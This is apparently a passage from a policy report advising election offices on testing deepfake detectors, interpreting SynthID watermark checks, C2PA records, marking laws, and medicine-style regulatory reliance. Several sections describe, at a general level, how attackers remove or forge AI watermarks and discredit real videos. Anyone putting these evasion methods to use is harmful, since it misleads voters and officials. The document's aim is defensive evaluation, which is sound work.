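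A detector can also mistake features of genuine footage for traces of AI. When a phone camera repeatedly refocused or produced grainy images in poor light, D3's false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points. Similarly, *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that background noise raised one audio detector's error rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent. Training with added noise reduced it to 2.55 per cent, so a vendor that knows about this weakness can largely fix it.

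Language affects detectors' accuracy, but the size of the effect varies. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained detectors on English and Chinese and tested them in 46 languages, using the same generators throughout. Errors rose in languages that were not in the training data, notably French and Hindi. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that errors across six South and Southeast Asian languages grew with distance from the training languages. But the amount of training data in a language explains little by itself. In *AT-ADD* (2026), a competition that compared results in 58 languages, the top five systems averaged 81.7 out of 100 in the languages with the least data and 86.8 in those with the most, and the best system scored almost the same in both groups.

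For recordings in which only some of the speech is fake, *SPADE* (2026) found that an unfamiliar generator reduced detection accuracy more than an unfamiliar language. Training on five other languages together cut the error rate on Japanese to 8.85 per cent, compared with 12 to 29 per cent when training on any one of them alone. An election authority should therefore ask the vendor about the second language, but even if the answer is "yes", it should still test the detector with noisy recordings and new generators.

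### What the field tests found

Researchers at Purdue University tested commercial tools on political images and videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that several vendors claimed accuracy above 98 per cent, but four of the nine image tools scored below 65 per cent. Because most of the collection was fake, a program that called everything fake would have scored 86 per cent on the images and 82 per cent on the videos. All three video tools scored below 82 per cent.

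The best image tool, Reality Defender, correctly classified 93.5 per cent of the images and missed only 5.5 per cent of the fakes. The published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged four of the 32 genuine images, or one in eight. On video, AI or Not wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 genuine clips, while Hive missed two-thirds of the fakes. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were so few genuine files, but a single accuracy figure would have hidden the difference between false alarms and missed fakes. The study also tested three detectors from a US military research programme that had ended. Two of them missed at least 97 per cent of the fake videos, which suggests that an unmaintained detector can quickly become useless.

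NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five tools for false alarms on 15 authentic photographs connected with the Iran war (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). ScamAI labelled six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT three, AI or Not one, and Hive and Sightengine none. But a tool can avoid false alarms by rarely flagging any image, and Sightengine detected only five of 15 photographs that NewsGuard had used AI to alter in misleading ways, while AI or Not detected all 15.

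Even a tool that made no errors on 15 photographs can make a serious mistake. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a café video to disprove rumours of his death, people shared a Hive result that gave a 96.9 per cent probability that the video was AI-generated. The video was authentic, and someone had apparently blurred the background slightly.

For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools and got better results with audio. Two of the seven tools that could check sound identified AI voices even after heavy alteration and recognised real voices. Most tools missed AI edits to real photographs. The newspaper also quotes Mike Perkins, a researcher who found text detectors unreliable.

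Fake videos of wars and disasters are harder to detect. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on videos that nine generators made by continuing real crisis footage from its first frame. Seven conventional detectors that had scored between 0.68 and 0.99 AUC on public tests averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on these videos. Models specially trained for detection caught 46 per cent of the fakes at first, but only 1.4 per cent after the researchers simulated sharing on social media. In the study by Liu and colleagues, none of 18 detectors caught more than 15 per cent of fakes when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of genuine videos. Those 18 were research systems with public code, so a commercial product may do better, but its vendor should have to show that it does.

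### WITNESS's cases and the TRIED benchmark

The best evidence from outside rich countries comes from WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video. Since 2023 its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has passed suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, 30 per cent of the cases came from Africa, 28 per cent each from Asia and Europe, and 14 per cent from Latin America. Audio made up 64 per cent of cases. Some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36 per cent of cases, and in 33 per cent the experts turned to other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts. People send WITNESS the files they cannot resolve themselves, so 36 per cent probably overstates how often the tools fail on ordinary clips, though it may be about right for a contested recording just before an election.

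In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) reports that some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer. In Sudan, tools failed on a walkie-talkie transmission because they had not been trained on anything like it. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes experts checking the tools who could not tell when the software was wrong because they did not know the language of the recording.

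WITNESS used these cases to write *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a benchmark in the form of a checklist, with no test files and no score. The checklist covers whether a tool works on real-world files, explains its results, suits its users, treats groups and languages fairly, stays up to date, and fits in with other ways of checking. An office can use it before a trial to rule out unsuitable products. The office can ask which languages and file types the vendor trained the tool on, whether the tool warns users about files outside that range, how long the vendor keeps uploads, and whether the vendor will withdraw the tool once it stops maintaining it. A vendor can fairly withhold some details, since a forger who knows exactly how a detector works can evade it more easily. The office has only the vendor's word for the answers, so a product that does well on the checklist still needs a trial.

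### Error rates and the share of fakes

Two numbers describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI-made items that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine items that it flags as AI-made. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a buyer can learn very little from a vendor that quotes only one.

The chance that a flagged clip is fake depends on the share of submitted clips that are fake, as well as on the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose citizens send an election authority 10,000 clips, of which 3 per cent, or 300, are fake. A detector with 95 per cent sensitivity and a 2 per cent false positive rate correctly flags 285 fake clips. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,700 genuine clips, or 194. About 59 per cent of the 479 flagged clips are therefore fake.

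In a set of 300 fakes and 9,700 genuine clips, a detector with 70 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false positive rate flags 210 fakes and 970 genuine clips, so only about 18 per cent of its flags are right. The best research detector that Liu and colleagues tested caught 14 per cent of fakes at a 1 per cent false positive rate. On the same set, it would flag 42 fakes and 97 genuine clips, so about 30 per cent of its flags would be right, but it would miss 258 fakes.

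| Share of clips that are fake | Flags that are right: 95% sensitivity, 2% false positive rate | Flags that are right: 70% sensitivity, 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 7% |
| 3% | 59% | 18% |
| 20% | 92% | 64% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% |

A vendor's demonstration often uses equal numbers of real and fake files, as in the bottom row. An authority that scans every file it receives is closer to the top row. It can estimate what share of those files are fake by having experts investigate a random sample.

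### A blind trial for a small office

The election authority from the earlier example needs to know how a detector performs on phone recordings in the country's second language. Two or three staff could find out with 300 genuine clips and 200 fakes. Uploading the 500 files by hand and noting the scores would take about 25 hours at three minutes per file, and preparing the files would take longer.

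The genuine clips must have a known origin. Staff can ask a hundred volunteers to record three clips each on their own phones, in markets and moving buses as well as quiet rooms. New recordings are better than broadcasts from the internet because the vendor may have trained its detector on those broadcasts. Some clips should be difficult to judge, with music, two people talking at once or a poor phone connection.

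The office should make the fakes with as many current generators as it can. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few samples from each of many generators test a detector better than a huge number from a few. Ten generators with 20 clips each would give 200 fakes. Some of these should be real recordings with only one sentence replaced. The office should clone the voices of the same volunteers, with their consent, so that the detector cannot score well by recognising speakers. Using volunteers also avoids making fake recordings of real candidates, which could do harm if they leaked.

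Staff should then send all 500 clips through the apps that people in the country use. They should save and upload the file again at each step, because forwarding may pass on the same copy. In Liu and colleagues' video tests, compression beyond five rounds made little difference, so the office could send some clips once and others five times. It should also play some through a loudspeaker and record them on another phone, since WITNESS has received leaked audio recorded that way. Genuine clips and fakes must get the same treatment, or the detector may separate them by file quality alone.

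Next, a member of staff hides the labels by renaming the files with random numbers, removing the metadata and cutting the clips to similar lengths. Only that person keeps the list of which files are fake. The office can send the vendor a hash of the list before the trial, in case the vendor later disputes the labels.

Before uploading any files, the office writes down the detector's version, the threshold and the pass mark, such as no false alarms on the 300 genuine clips and at least 160 of the 200 fakes caught. It also decides how to count files that the tool rejects, because a detector that rejects 200 difficult clips and classifies the other 300 correctly should not get a perfect score. Incode, one of the products in the Purdue study, rejects images in which it finds no face.

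Finally, someone compares the scores with the list. This can be a university statistician or the state audit office, for example, but not the vendor or the official who wants to buy the product.

### How many clips are enough

The rule of three, which set the limit on dangerous chatbot answers in the staged deployment described earlier, also gives the number of genuine clips needed to test a detector's false positive rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent genuine clips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is close to 3/*n* when the rate is small. A claim of 1 per cent or less therefore requires about 300 genuine clips without a false alarm. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes on NewsGuard's 15 authentic photographs, but that is compatible with a false positive rate of almost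 20 per cent.

A trial that allows no false alarms can fail a good detector. One that wrongly flags one genuine clip in 1,000 still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300. The office can allow one false alarm if it tests about 475 genuine clips, or two if it tests about 630, and still support the 1 per cent claim, but it has to choose between these options before the trial.

Refuting a claim takes fewer clips than confirming it. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag four or more of 100 genuine clips less than 2 per cent of the time. A poorer office could start with 100 clips and continue only if the detector does well.

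The calculation is valid only if the clips are independent and resemble the ones the authority will receive. Three hundred clips from one newsreader would mostly test the detector on that newsreader's voice. Measuring sensitivity also requires a reasonably large sample. If a detector catches 80 of 100 fakes, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 71 and 87 per cent.

### How trials go wrong

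Vendors can choose flattering samples without cheating. AI or Not advertises 98.9 per cent accuracy, based on its own evaluation on a public academic dataset. That dataset may be a fair test for some uses, but not for compressed phone recordings from a particular country. Vendors can also train on public datasets, which makes them less reliable as tests. Roca and colleagues, who published one such dataset, advise buyers not to judge commercial products on it.

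An office can also spoil its own trial by tuning the detector to the test clips. If staff try ten thresholds and report the best result, the detector will look better than it is. The same happens if the vendor sees which files the detector got wrong, fixes those errors and takes the test again. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues keep their labels on a server that returns only overall scores. An office can do the same by hand, keeping the labels to itself and giving the vendor only overall scores. It should also keep some clips that no vendor has received. Adjusting the threshold for local recordings is often sensible, but the office should do so on one set of clips and test on another.

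Updates are harder to deal with because detectors need them. When The New York Times shared its results with the vendors, several replied that a better version was coming soon. A new version may well catch more fakes but could also raise more false alarms, and the old trial cannot show whether it does. The authority should run 100 of the reserved clips through each new version, even if its contract guarantees a dated version and notice of changes. It also has to add fakes from new generators every few months, even if the detector has not changed. The vendor may have a copy of any clip the authority has uploaded, so staff must keep making new ones.

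### Which decisions a detector can support

Staff can use a detector that passes to decide what to examine first. With 95 per cent sensitivity and a 2 per cent false positive rate, the authority would investigate 479 clips instead of 10,000 and miss 15 fakes. It could also respond to a flag by asking a broadcaster for the original file, or by waiting an hour before reposting the clip.

A flag alone should not lead the authority to remove a clip, accuse someone or disqualify a candidate. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that the authorities were using as evidence against protesters. WITNESS's experts found that the cause was blurring and a red circle drawn to mark an important detail. A recording that isn't flagged may still be fake, either because the detector missed it or because a human impersonator made it without AI.

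Asking an official to watch a clip more carefully does little to guard against deepfakes. Liu and colleagues showed 22 videos to 212 students and 13 AI specialists, who judged them correctly about 55 per cent of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students. People do better when they investigate. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, but it showed a large crowd from several camera angles, which suggested it was real. In Bolivia, a linguist who was a native Spanish speaker helped confirm that a recording of former president Evo Morales was authentic from the rhythm and grammar of his speech.

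The trial also helps the authority interpret the 71 per cent score for the recording of the candidate offering money for ballots. Suppose that 15 of the 300 genuine clips (5 per cent) and 40 of the 200 fakes (20 per cent) scored between 65 and 77 per cent. A score in this range is then four times as likely for a fake as for a genuine clip. If other evidence had led officials to put the chance that the recording is fake at 50 per cent, the score should raise their estimate to 80 per cent. If they had put the chance at 10 per cent, it should rise to only about 31 per cent.

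Neither figure is enough to clear the candidate or convict them of buying votes. The authority still has to look for the first person who shared the recording, ask who else was in the room, and have a forensic expert compare the voice with authentic speeches. If it cannot finish before the vote, it should announce that it does not know whether the recording is genuine. If it publishes the detector's score, it should include the error rates from the trial.

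## Using a watermark when the vendor holds the key

A watermark checker can be much more reliable than a detector for the files it covers, because the vendor deliberately added a signal to those files. But anyone who can read the signal freely can also learn to erase it, so vendors usually don't share the means of reading it. An election office therefore has to ask the vendor, or use the vendor's software, to find out whether a file contains the watermark.

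The best-documented system is Google's SynthID. PPC Land reports that by May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio.

### How SynthID marks text

A language model writes by choosing the next token, often a whole word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Often several candidates would do. After "officials counted the votes", the model might find "again" and "twice" about equally likely. SynthID hides its signal in such choices, by a method that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in October 2024:

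1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. From that number, it gives every possible next token a series of scores, each of them 0 or 1.
3. It draws a group of candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a word that fits badly rarely gets in.
4. The candidates compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The higher score wins, chance settles ties, and each round uses the next score in the series.
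5. The model writes the winner, and the software starts again for the next token.

Readers don't notice the watermark because every candidate word was plausible. In a trial with nearly 20 million answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

To check a text, the software recalculates the scores with the same key and averages them. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt. In unmarked text about half the scores are 1, and in marked text the share is higher.

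The check is a statistical test. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word scores either 0 or 1 and the mark raises the share of 1s from 50 to 60 per cent. An unmarked text of 200 words contains 100 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the checker flags any text with at least 117 ones, it wrongly flags about 1 per cent of unmarked texts. Marked texts average 120 ones, so it catches only about 69 per cent of them. With 800 words, the threshold for the same false positive rate is 433 and marked texts average 480, so the checker catches nearly all of them. With 50 words, it catches about 16 per cent.

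SynthID does better because it uses many scores per token, but it too needs a reasonably long text, and one in which the model had real choices of wording. A list of polling stations carries almost no signal. Editing also weakens the mark. If replacing half the words in the 800-word text lowers the share of 1s to 55 per cent, the checker catches only about 70 per cent of such texts. Translating the text with another program removes nearly all the evidence.

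### How SynthID marks images

For images, SynthID uses two neural networks that Google trains together. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe an *encoder*, which makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, and a *decoder*, which looks for those changes. During training, software crops, rotates, compresses and recolours the images between the two steps, so the encoder has to learn a pattern that survives ordinary editing. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise

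average of [ loss(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + loss(*g*(*t*(*x*)), unmarked) ], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is an image, *t* is a random edit, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. The final condition keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked image below a small limit *ε*. A higher limit would allow a tougher mark, but people might see it.

The decoder produces a detection score and a *payload*. Google chooses the score above which an image counts as watermarked. The payload is a string of bits that can distinguish, for example, one company's images from another's.

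Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O, a version it offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. The company set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. The decoder then found 99.98 per cent of the marks after edits of random strength, and 99.72 per cent when each edit was as severe as the test allowed. The best competing system found 83.37 per cent in the severe test. After severe combinations of edits, SynthID-O still found 98 per cent of the marks but read only 89 per cent of the payload bits correctly, before any error correction. An office may therefore learn that a picture has a mark without learning whose mark it is.

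These results are good, but the vendor produced them, and they cover only still images and everyday edits. They do not include error rates for video or sound, or show what happens when someone tries to remove the mark.

### What each answer means

One of the two answers Google's public checker can give is "Watermark detected". According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, this means that the file contains the signal and that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited it. A campaign worker who uses Google's AI to remove a lamp post from a real photograph also adds a mark, so Simons (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that a mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. For video and audio, the checker shows which segments contain the signal, and the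 office should compare those with the part in dispute. Google acknowledges that, very rarely, the checker finds a mark in a file that never had one.

"Watermark not detected" means only that the checker found no confident signal. It does not show that the file is genuine. Editing or an attack may have destroyed the mark, or another company's model may have made the file. The checker's own page warns, "This is not a general AI detector." A fake can also lack a readable mark for less obvious reasons:

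- A participating company made it with a product that does not add the mark, or before adopting SynthID. In May 2026, heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reported that OpenAI was marking only images from ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface.
- Someone made it with an open-weight model on their own computer. SynthID adds the image mark as a separate step after generation, so whoever runs the model can leave that step out.
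- The vendor decided not to mark that kind of image. Gowal and colleagues mention nearly uniform pictures as candidates for this, and a forged official notice in black type on white paper might be one.

A negative answer should therefore change an official's opinion only a little. If an official thinks a video has a 50 per cent chance of being fake, and the checker finds a mark in four out of ten fakes, a negative answer should lower that estimate to about 38 per cent.

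### Removing and forging marks

According to Gowal and colleagues, an attacker's main aim may be either to remove the mark from a fake, so that nobody can trace it to AI, or to forge a mark on something real. In an election, forgery could do as much damage as removal, because a candidate filmed taking a bribe could dismiss the film as fake if a respected company's tool linked it to AI.

An attacker's chances depend on their access. Most people can only submit files and see the answer. A partner company also has the same image with and without the mark, which makes attacks easier, and someone with a copy of the decoder can try endless small changes on their own machine. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and Google aims to make large-scale attacks by outsiders too expensive.

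Recent tests suggest that a skilled attacker can remove SynthID's image mark. *MarkNull* (2026) tried several attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3, then used Gemini to check for the marks. SynthID resisted one type of attack but failed badly against the more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and the test did not include video. EBU Spotlight reports that people have also published tools that they say remove SynthID marks.

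Most forgery results come from other watermarks. *PGID* (2026) studied research systems that add the mark while generating the image. After removal attacks, almost none of these systems could detect their marks, and they accepted nearly 100 per cent of forged images as genuinely marked. *PGID*'s proposed defence restored detection after removal to nearly 100 per cent, but attackers have not yet had much time to adapt to it. For text, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) reported that an attacker who spent less than $50 on queries could forge or remove several research watermarks more than 80 per cent of the time on average.

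The easiest way to use the watermark to discredit a real video is to run the video through a participating company's AI editing tool, which adds a valid mark, and then circulate the new copy. This requires no technical skill. The checker will correctly report a mark, and the politician's supporters will say that Google has proved the video fake. The list of marked segments will not help if the tool altered the whole clip. The office should therefore look for the first upload before it announces a positive result, because an earlier copy without the mark would help show that the mark was added later.

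### Who can use the checker

Google launched its SynthID Detector website in May 2025 and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list (Google, *SynthID Detector*). The public got access first through the Gemini app, which added video checks in December 2025, and later through Google's search engine and Chrome browser. In May 2026 Google also offered organisations early access to a programming interface that lets their own software submit files. InfoQ (2026) reports that organisations had to register for it and that Google says it does not keep the images.

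In October 2026 the Detector website opened to anyone willing to sign in. It accepts 20 image, video and audio formats but no text. According to Rijo, Google sets a daily limit, bans checking files in bulk with software, and deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a "media signature" of it for 24 hours. Google told reporters that people were already making a million checks a day across its products.

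More companies now use the mark too. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as partners whose files the Detector can recognise, and says that Apple will follow. ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company, announced in May that it would adopt SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) named it as a partner in July. But in October its logo was not among the four on the Detector's front page. A negative result may therefore not rule out ElevenLabs, so an office with a suspicious voice recording should also try that company's own checker.

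Wider adoption saves work because one check covers several vendors, but a mistake or security failure at Google then affects all of them.

### What the office still cannot control

Google chooses the threshold, and the election office cannot inspect it. Google can also change it without replacing the watermarks already in circulation, because the decoder is separate from the encoder. Gowal and colleagues recommend continual updates to the decoder, which makes sense when new attacks appear, but a video that tested negative in March could then test positive in April. The office would not know whether the threshold, the decoder or only the compression of its copy had changed.

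The office can measure part of this itself. Staff can make 60 short videos with a Google tool, send them through the messaging apps that local people use, and count how many marks the checker still finds. They can repeat the test with 20 of them each month. If the number found drops from 19 to 12, something has changed. Checking the false positive rate is much harder. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 genuine clips without a false alarm, which is hardly practical on a website that has a daily limit and bans automated checks.

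To check a video, the office has to sign in and upload the file, so Google could also learn which country's electoral commission is investigating it and when. This hardly matters if the video has already spread widely, but it matters more if the video came from an informant or shows the inside of a security building. Google promises to delete the upload, but the office cannot verify that it has.

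Finally, Google can restrict or close the service, and the US government might order it to, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. If this happened during a campaign, an office that had announced "we check every video with SynthID" would have to explain why it had stopped.

### Other ways to hold the key

Google's strongest reason for keeping the decoder secret is that, after a leak, it could mark new images differently but could not change the marks on the billions already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues warn that removal is "particularly easy" against open models, because an attacker with the decoder can keep altering an image until the decoder stops finding a mark. Attackers can try the same thing more slowly through the public website. Daily limits and the ban on bulk checks make the site less useful to them, and the 24-hour signature could help Google notice someone submitting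 slightly different copies of one file.

A *publicly usable detection key* would let anyone read a mark without being able to create one. Digital signatures already work this way, with a private key for signing and a public one for checking. An election office could run the check on its own computer without anyone else knowing. But a common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, and SynthID-O's payload has only 136. The detector must also recover every bit correctly, so the mark would need extra space for error correction. Gowal and colleagues list larger payloads and public checking through signatures as future work. Even then, the signature would protect only against forgery, since an attacker could use the public key to confirm that they had removed the mark.

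Google has published the code for its text-marking method, and developers can use it with their own keys. Outsiders can therefore study the method, but they cannot check Gemini's text for the watermark because Google keeps its own keys private.

With an *escrowed key*, the vendor deposits a working decoder and its keys with a body outside its control, such as a court laboratory or a regional institute. That body could test the decoder on thousands of marked and unmarked files, publish the error rates, and check suspicious videos for election offices without telling the vendor. It could continue this work even if the vendor shut down its website. But thieves would have another place to attack, and the body would need each new version of the decoder. For small states, escrow at one well-protected institute still seems better than giving every government a copy, because some governments would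 like to know how to remove the marks.

A signed origin record avoids the secrecy problem. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or AI program attaches a record of how it made or edited the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record. Free software can confirm, without contacting the vendor, who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reports that the coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026 and that OpenAI had joined Adobe and Microsoft on its steering committee.

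These records are easy to lose because screenshots do not contain them and many apps remove them when users share a file. OpenAI therefore uses both a record, which provides detail, and a SynthID watermark, which may survive when the record does not. heise online explains that an identifier in the watermark can sometimes help recover the lost record.

A valid signature shows only who vouched for the file, and the office must still decide whether to trust them. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera had not taken, and it later revoked its certificates. Most users also rely on a list of trusted signers that the coalition manages, although a state could keep its own. An election authority can benefit from the standard most directly by signing its own announcements, so that journalists can check whether a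 video in its name came from it.

### Marking rules in the EU, California, India and China

| Place | Date in force | What must have a mark | Checking tool for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | AI-made or AI-altered images, video, audio and text, with some exceptions | Vendors must make one available; companies that signed the code of practice must make it free, with a narrow exception |
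| California | 2 August 2026 | Images, video and audio from generators with more than a million monthly users | Large vendors must provide one free |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio | None required |
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | None required |

The EU's AI Act requires vendors to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for breaking this requirement is the same as for refusing the European Commission access to a model. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a vendor that marks its output but gives people no way to detect the mark has not complied.

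The guidelines, which are not binding, also recommend that vendors rely on publicly available standards that anyone can build into a checker, ideally one that runs on the user's own device. A vendor may use its own checker only until such standards exist. This would remove much of the dependence on vendors, but it conflicts with Google DeepMind's warning about open decoders. The Commission wants the eventual standard to be secure as well as local, and nobody has yet shown how to achieve both for a watermark that must survive deliberate attack.

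The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires both a signed record and an invisible watermark. For plain text, which cannot carry a record, a watermark is enough. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

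Several of the code's terms would help an election office. Regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get unlimited free checks. Google's ban on bulk checks through its website does not necessarily break this promise, since Google could give these bodies access through the programming interface. Users can download a signed result with a hash of the file and the time of the check, which would be useful in court. A vendor that closes its checker without replacing it must hand it over to the European authorities, which is a limited form of escrow.

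Fact-checkers have had to upload images by hand to each company's checker, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The code also requires signatories to make their checkers work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public label in the file that shows which checker to use.

Two weaknesses remain. The code lets vendors measure the reliability of their marks with their own benchmarks until recognised tests exist, and it lets them restrict text checkers to verified experts because the results for text are less reliable. Vendors are still working out how to mark text. Anthropic explained only in August how it would mark Claude's text, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

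California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, requires large vendors to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the vendor, the system and the time of creation. The law does not cover text. Vendors must also provide a free checker, but it only has to recognise their own content, and they may limit access to it to deal with a demonstrable security risk. The penalty for a breach is $5,000 a day.

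India and China make online platforms do more of the work. India's amended rules require services that create realistic synthetic media to add a visible or audible label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. China requires visible labels on content that could mislead people, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. It encourages watermarks but does not require them. Chinese platforms must read the metadata and label a post as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Neither country gives people a legal right to a tool for checking a label.

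An election office elsewhere cannot enforce any of these laws, but it can ask a vendor for the terms the vendor has already accepted in Europe, particularly unlimited checks and signed results. These terms place little burden on the vendor, and a refusal would be awkward to defend during an election.

### When a suspect video arrives

Suppose that on the Thursday before a vote, an election office receives a video that seems to show a polling official filling in a stack of blank ballots. Before the campaign, the office should have opened accounts with the main checkers, found a contact at each company, and tried the checkers on files of known origin. It can then take the following steps.

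1. Save the file exactly as it arrived, record its hash, and note who sent it and when. Ask the sender for the original, because forwarding damages watermarks and often removes origin records.
2. Decide whether the file is safe to upload. If it could identify an informant or a voter, consider sending only the disputed seconds with faces blurred, although this may make a mark harder to find.
3. Look for a C2PA record with software on the office's own computer. If there is one, check who signed it, whether the signature is valid, and which edits it lists.
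4. Upload the best copy to Google's checker, then try those of other vendors. Check the soundtrack separately with the tools of voice-cloning companies, since someone may have put a false voice on real pictures. Save each answer with the time, the name of the tool and, where the vendor offers one, a signed result.
5. If a checker finds a mark, see which segments it covers and search for an earlier copy without one. Ask the vendor which product added the mark and whether the product generated the scene or only edited it. The vendor may require a court order before it answers.
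6. If no checker finds a mark, continue as if nobody had run the check. Use a detector that the office has tested on local material to help decide what to examine next, then find the person who filmed the video, compare the room with the polling station, and count the ballots.
7. Publish only what the check established. After a positive answer, the office could write: "Google's tool found an AI watermark in seconds 12 to 19. We are finding out what was changed." After a negative one: "The tools we used found no AI watermark. This does not show that the video is genuine."

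If the watermark appears throughout the video and the office finds no earlier copy, the office has strong evidence that somebody used AI on the file, but it should still ask the polling official where they were that day. Checking the ballots may settle the question before the vendor replies.

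## Relying on another regulator: the record of medicines

A small election office can test a detector, but it cannot inspect a company that trains frontier models, so it has to use somebody else's findings. Medicine regulators have faced this problem for decades, because few countries can inspect every foreign factory that supplies their pharmacies. Under *regulatory reliance*, a regulator uses another authority's assessment as evidence but makes its own decision. Reliance has shortened the wait for some HIV and malaria drugs by a year or more. In 2022, dozens of Gambian children died from cough syrup that had been allowed into the country under a careless substitute for reliance.

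Most countries need some help of this kind. *Prequalification of health products* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), states that 70 per cent of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. *Reliance and Collaborative Registration Procedure* (Mubangizi, 2023) gives almost the same figure, along with a narrower count of 98 countries (51 per cent) that have limited capacity for a regulator's core work. The 70 per cent is probably a rough estimate that WHO seldom revises, but even the lower count covers half the world's countries.

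### How a foreign medicine gets in

The easiest evidence for an importing country to obtain is a certificate from the exporting country's regulator. A certificate of *good manufacturing practice* confirms that a factory met the rules on hygiene, record-keeping and quality control when inspectors visited. The importing official learns that somebody checked the factory, but not what they found or how thoroughly they checked. Syrup the factory makes a year later may be quite different. Exporting countries may also apply looser rules to medicines for export than to those sold at home, according to Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023) in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*.

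*Prequalification* gives the importer much more. WHO started it in 1987 to advise UNICEF, the UN children's agency, on which vaccines to buy, and had listed more than 1,700 products by the end of 2025. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* describes the process in detail:

1. WHO invites applications for a particular product, defined by its ingredient and dose. Any manufacturer may apply.
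2. The manufacturer sends a dossier with its test results, production methods, quality controls and labels, and evidence that the product survives high temperatures.
3. WHO's assessors study the dossier and send back questions. They aim to finish a full assessment within 270 days. For some products, notably vaccines, WHO may also have samples tested in a laboratory.
4. Inspectors visit the factory on an agreed date, watch the production line, examine records and interview staff. If a regulator with equivalent standards has inspected the site recently, they may study its report instead.
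5. WHO lists the product together with the factories it has approved. Most international agencies that buy medicines require either this listing or approval by a highly rated regulator.
6. The manufacturer reports later changes, and WHO monitors the product through further inspections, complaints and recalls. It can suspend a product or remove it from the list.

An outside review in 2019 found that the whole process usually took a year or less. Agreeing on the inspection date is a weakness, because a factory can tidy up before the inspectors arrive.

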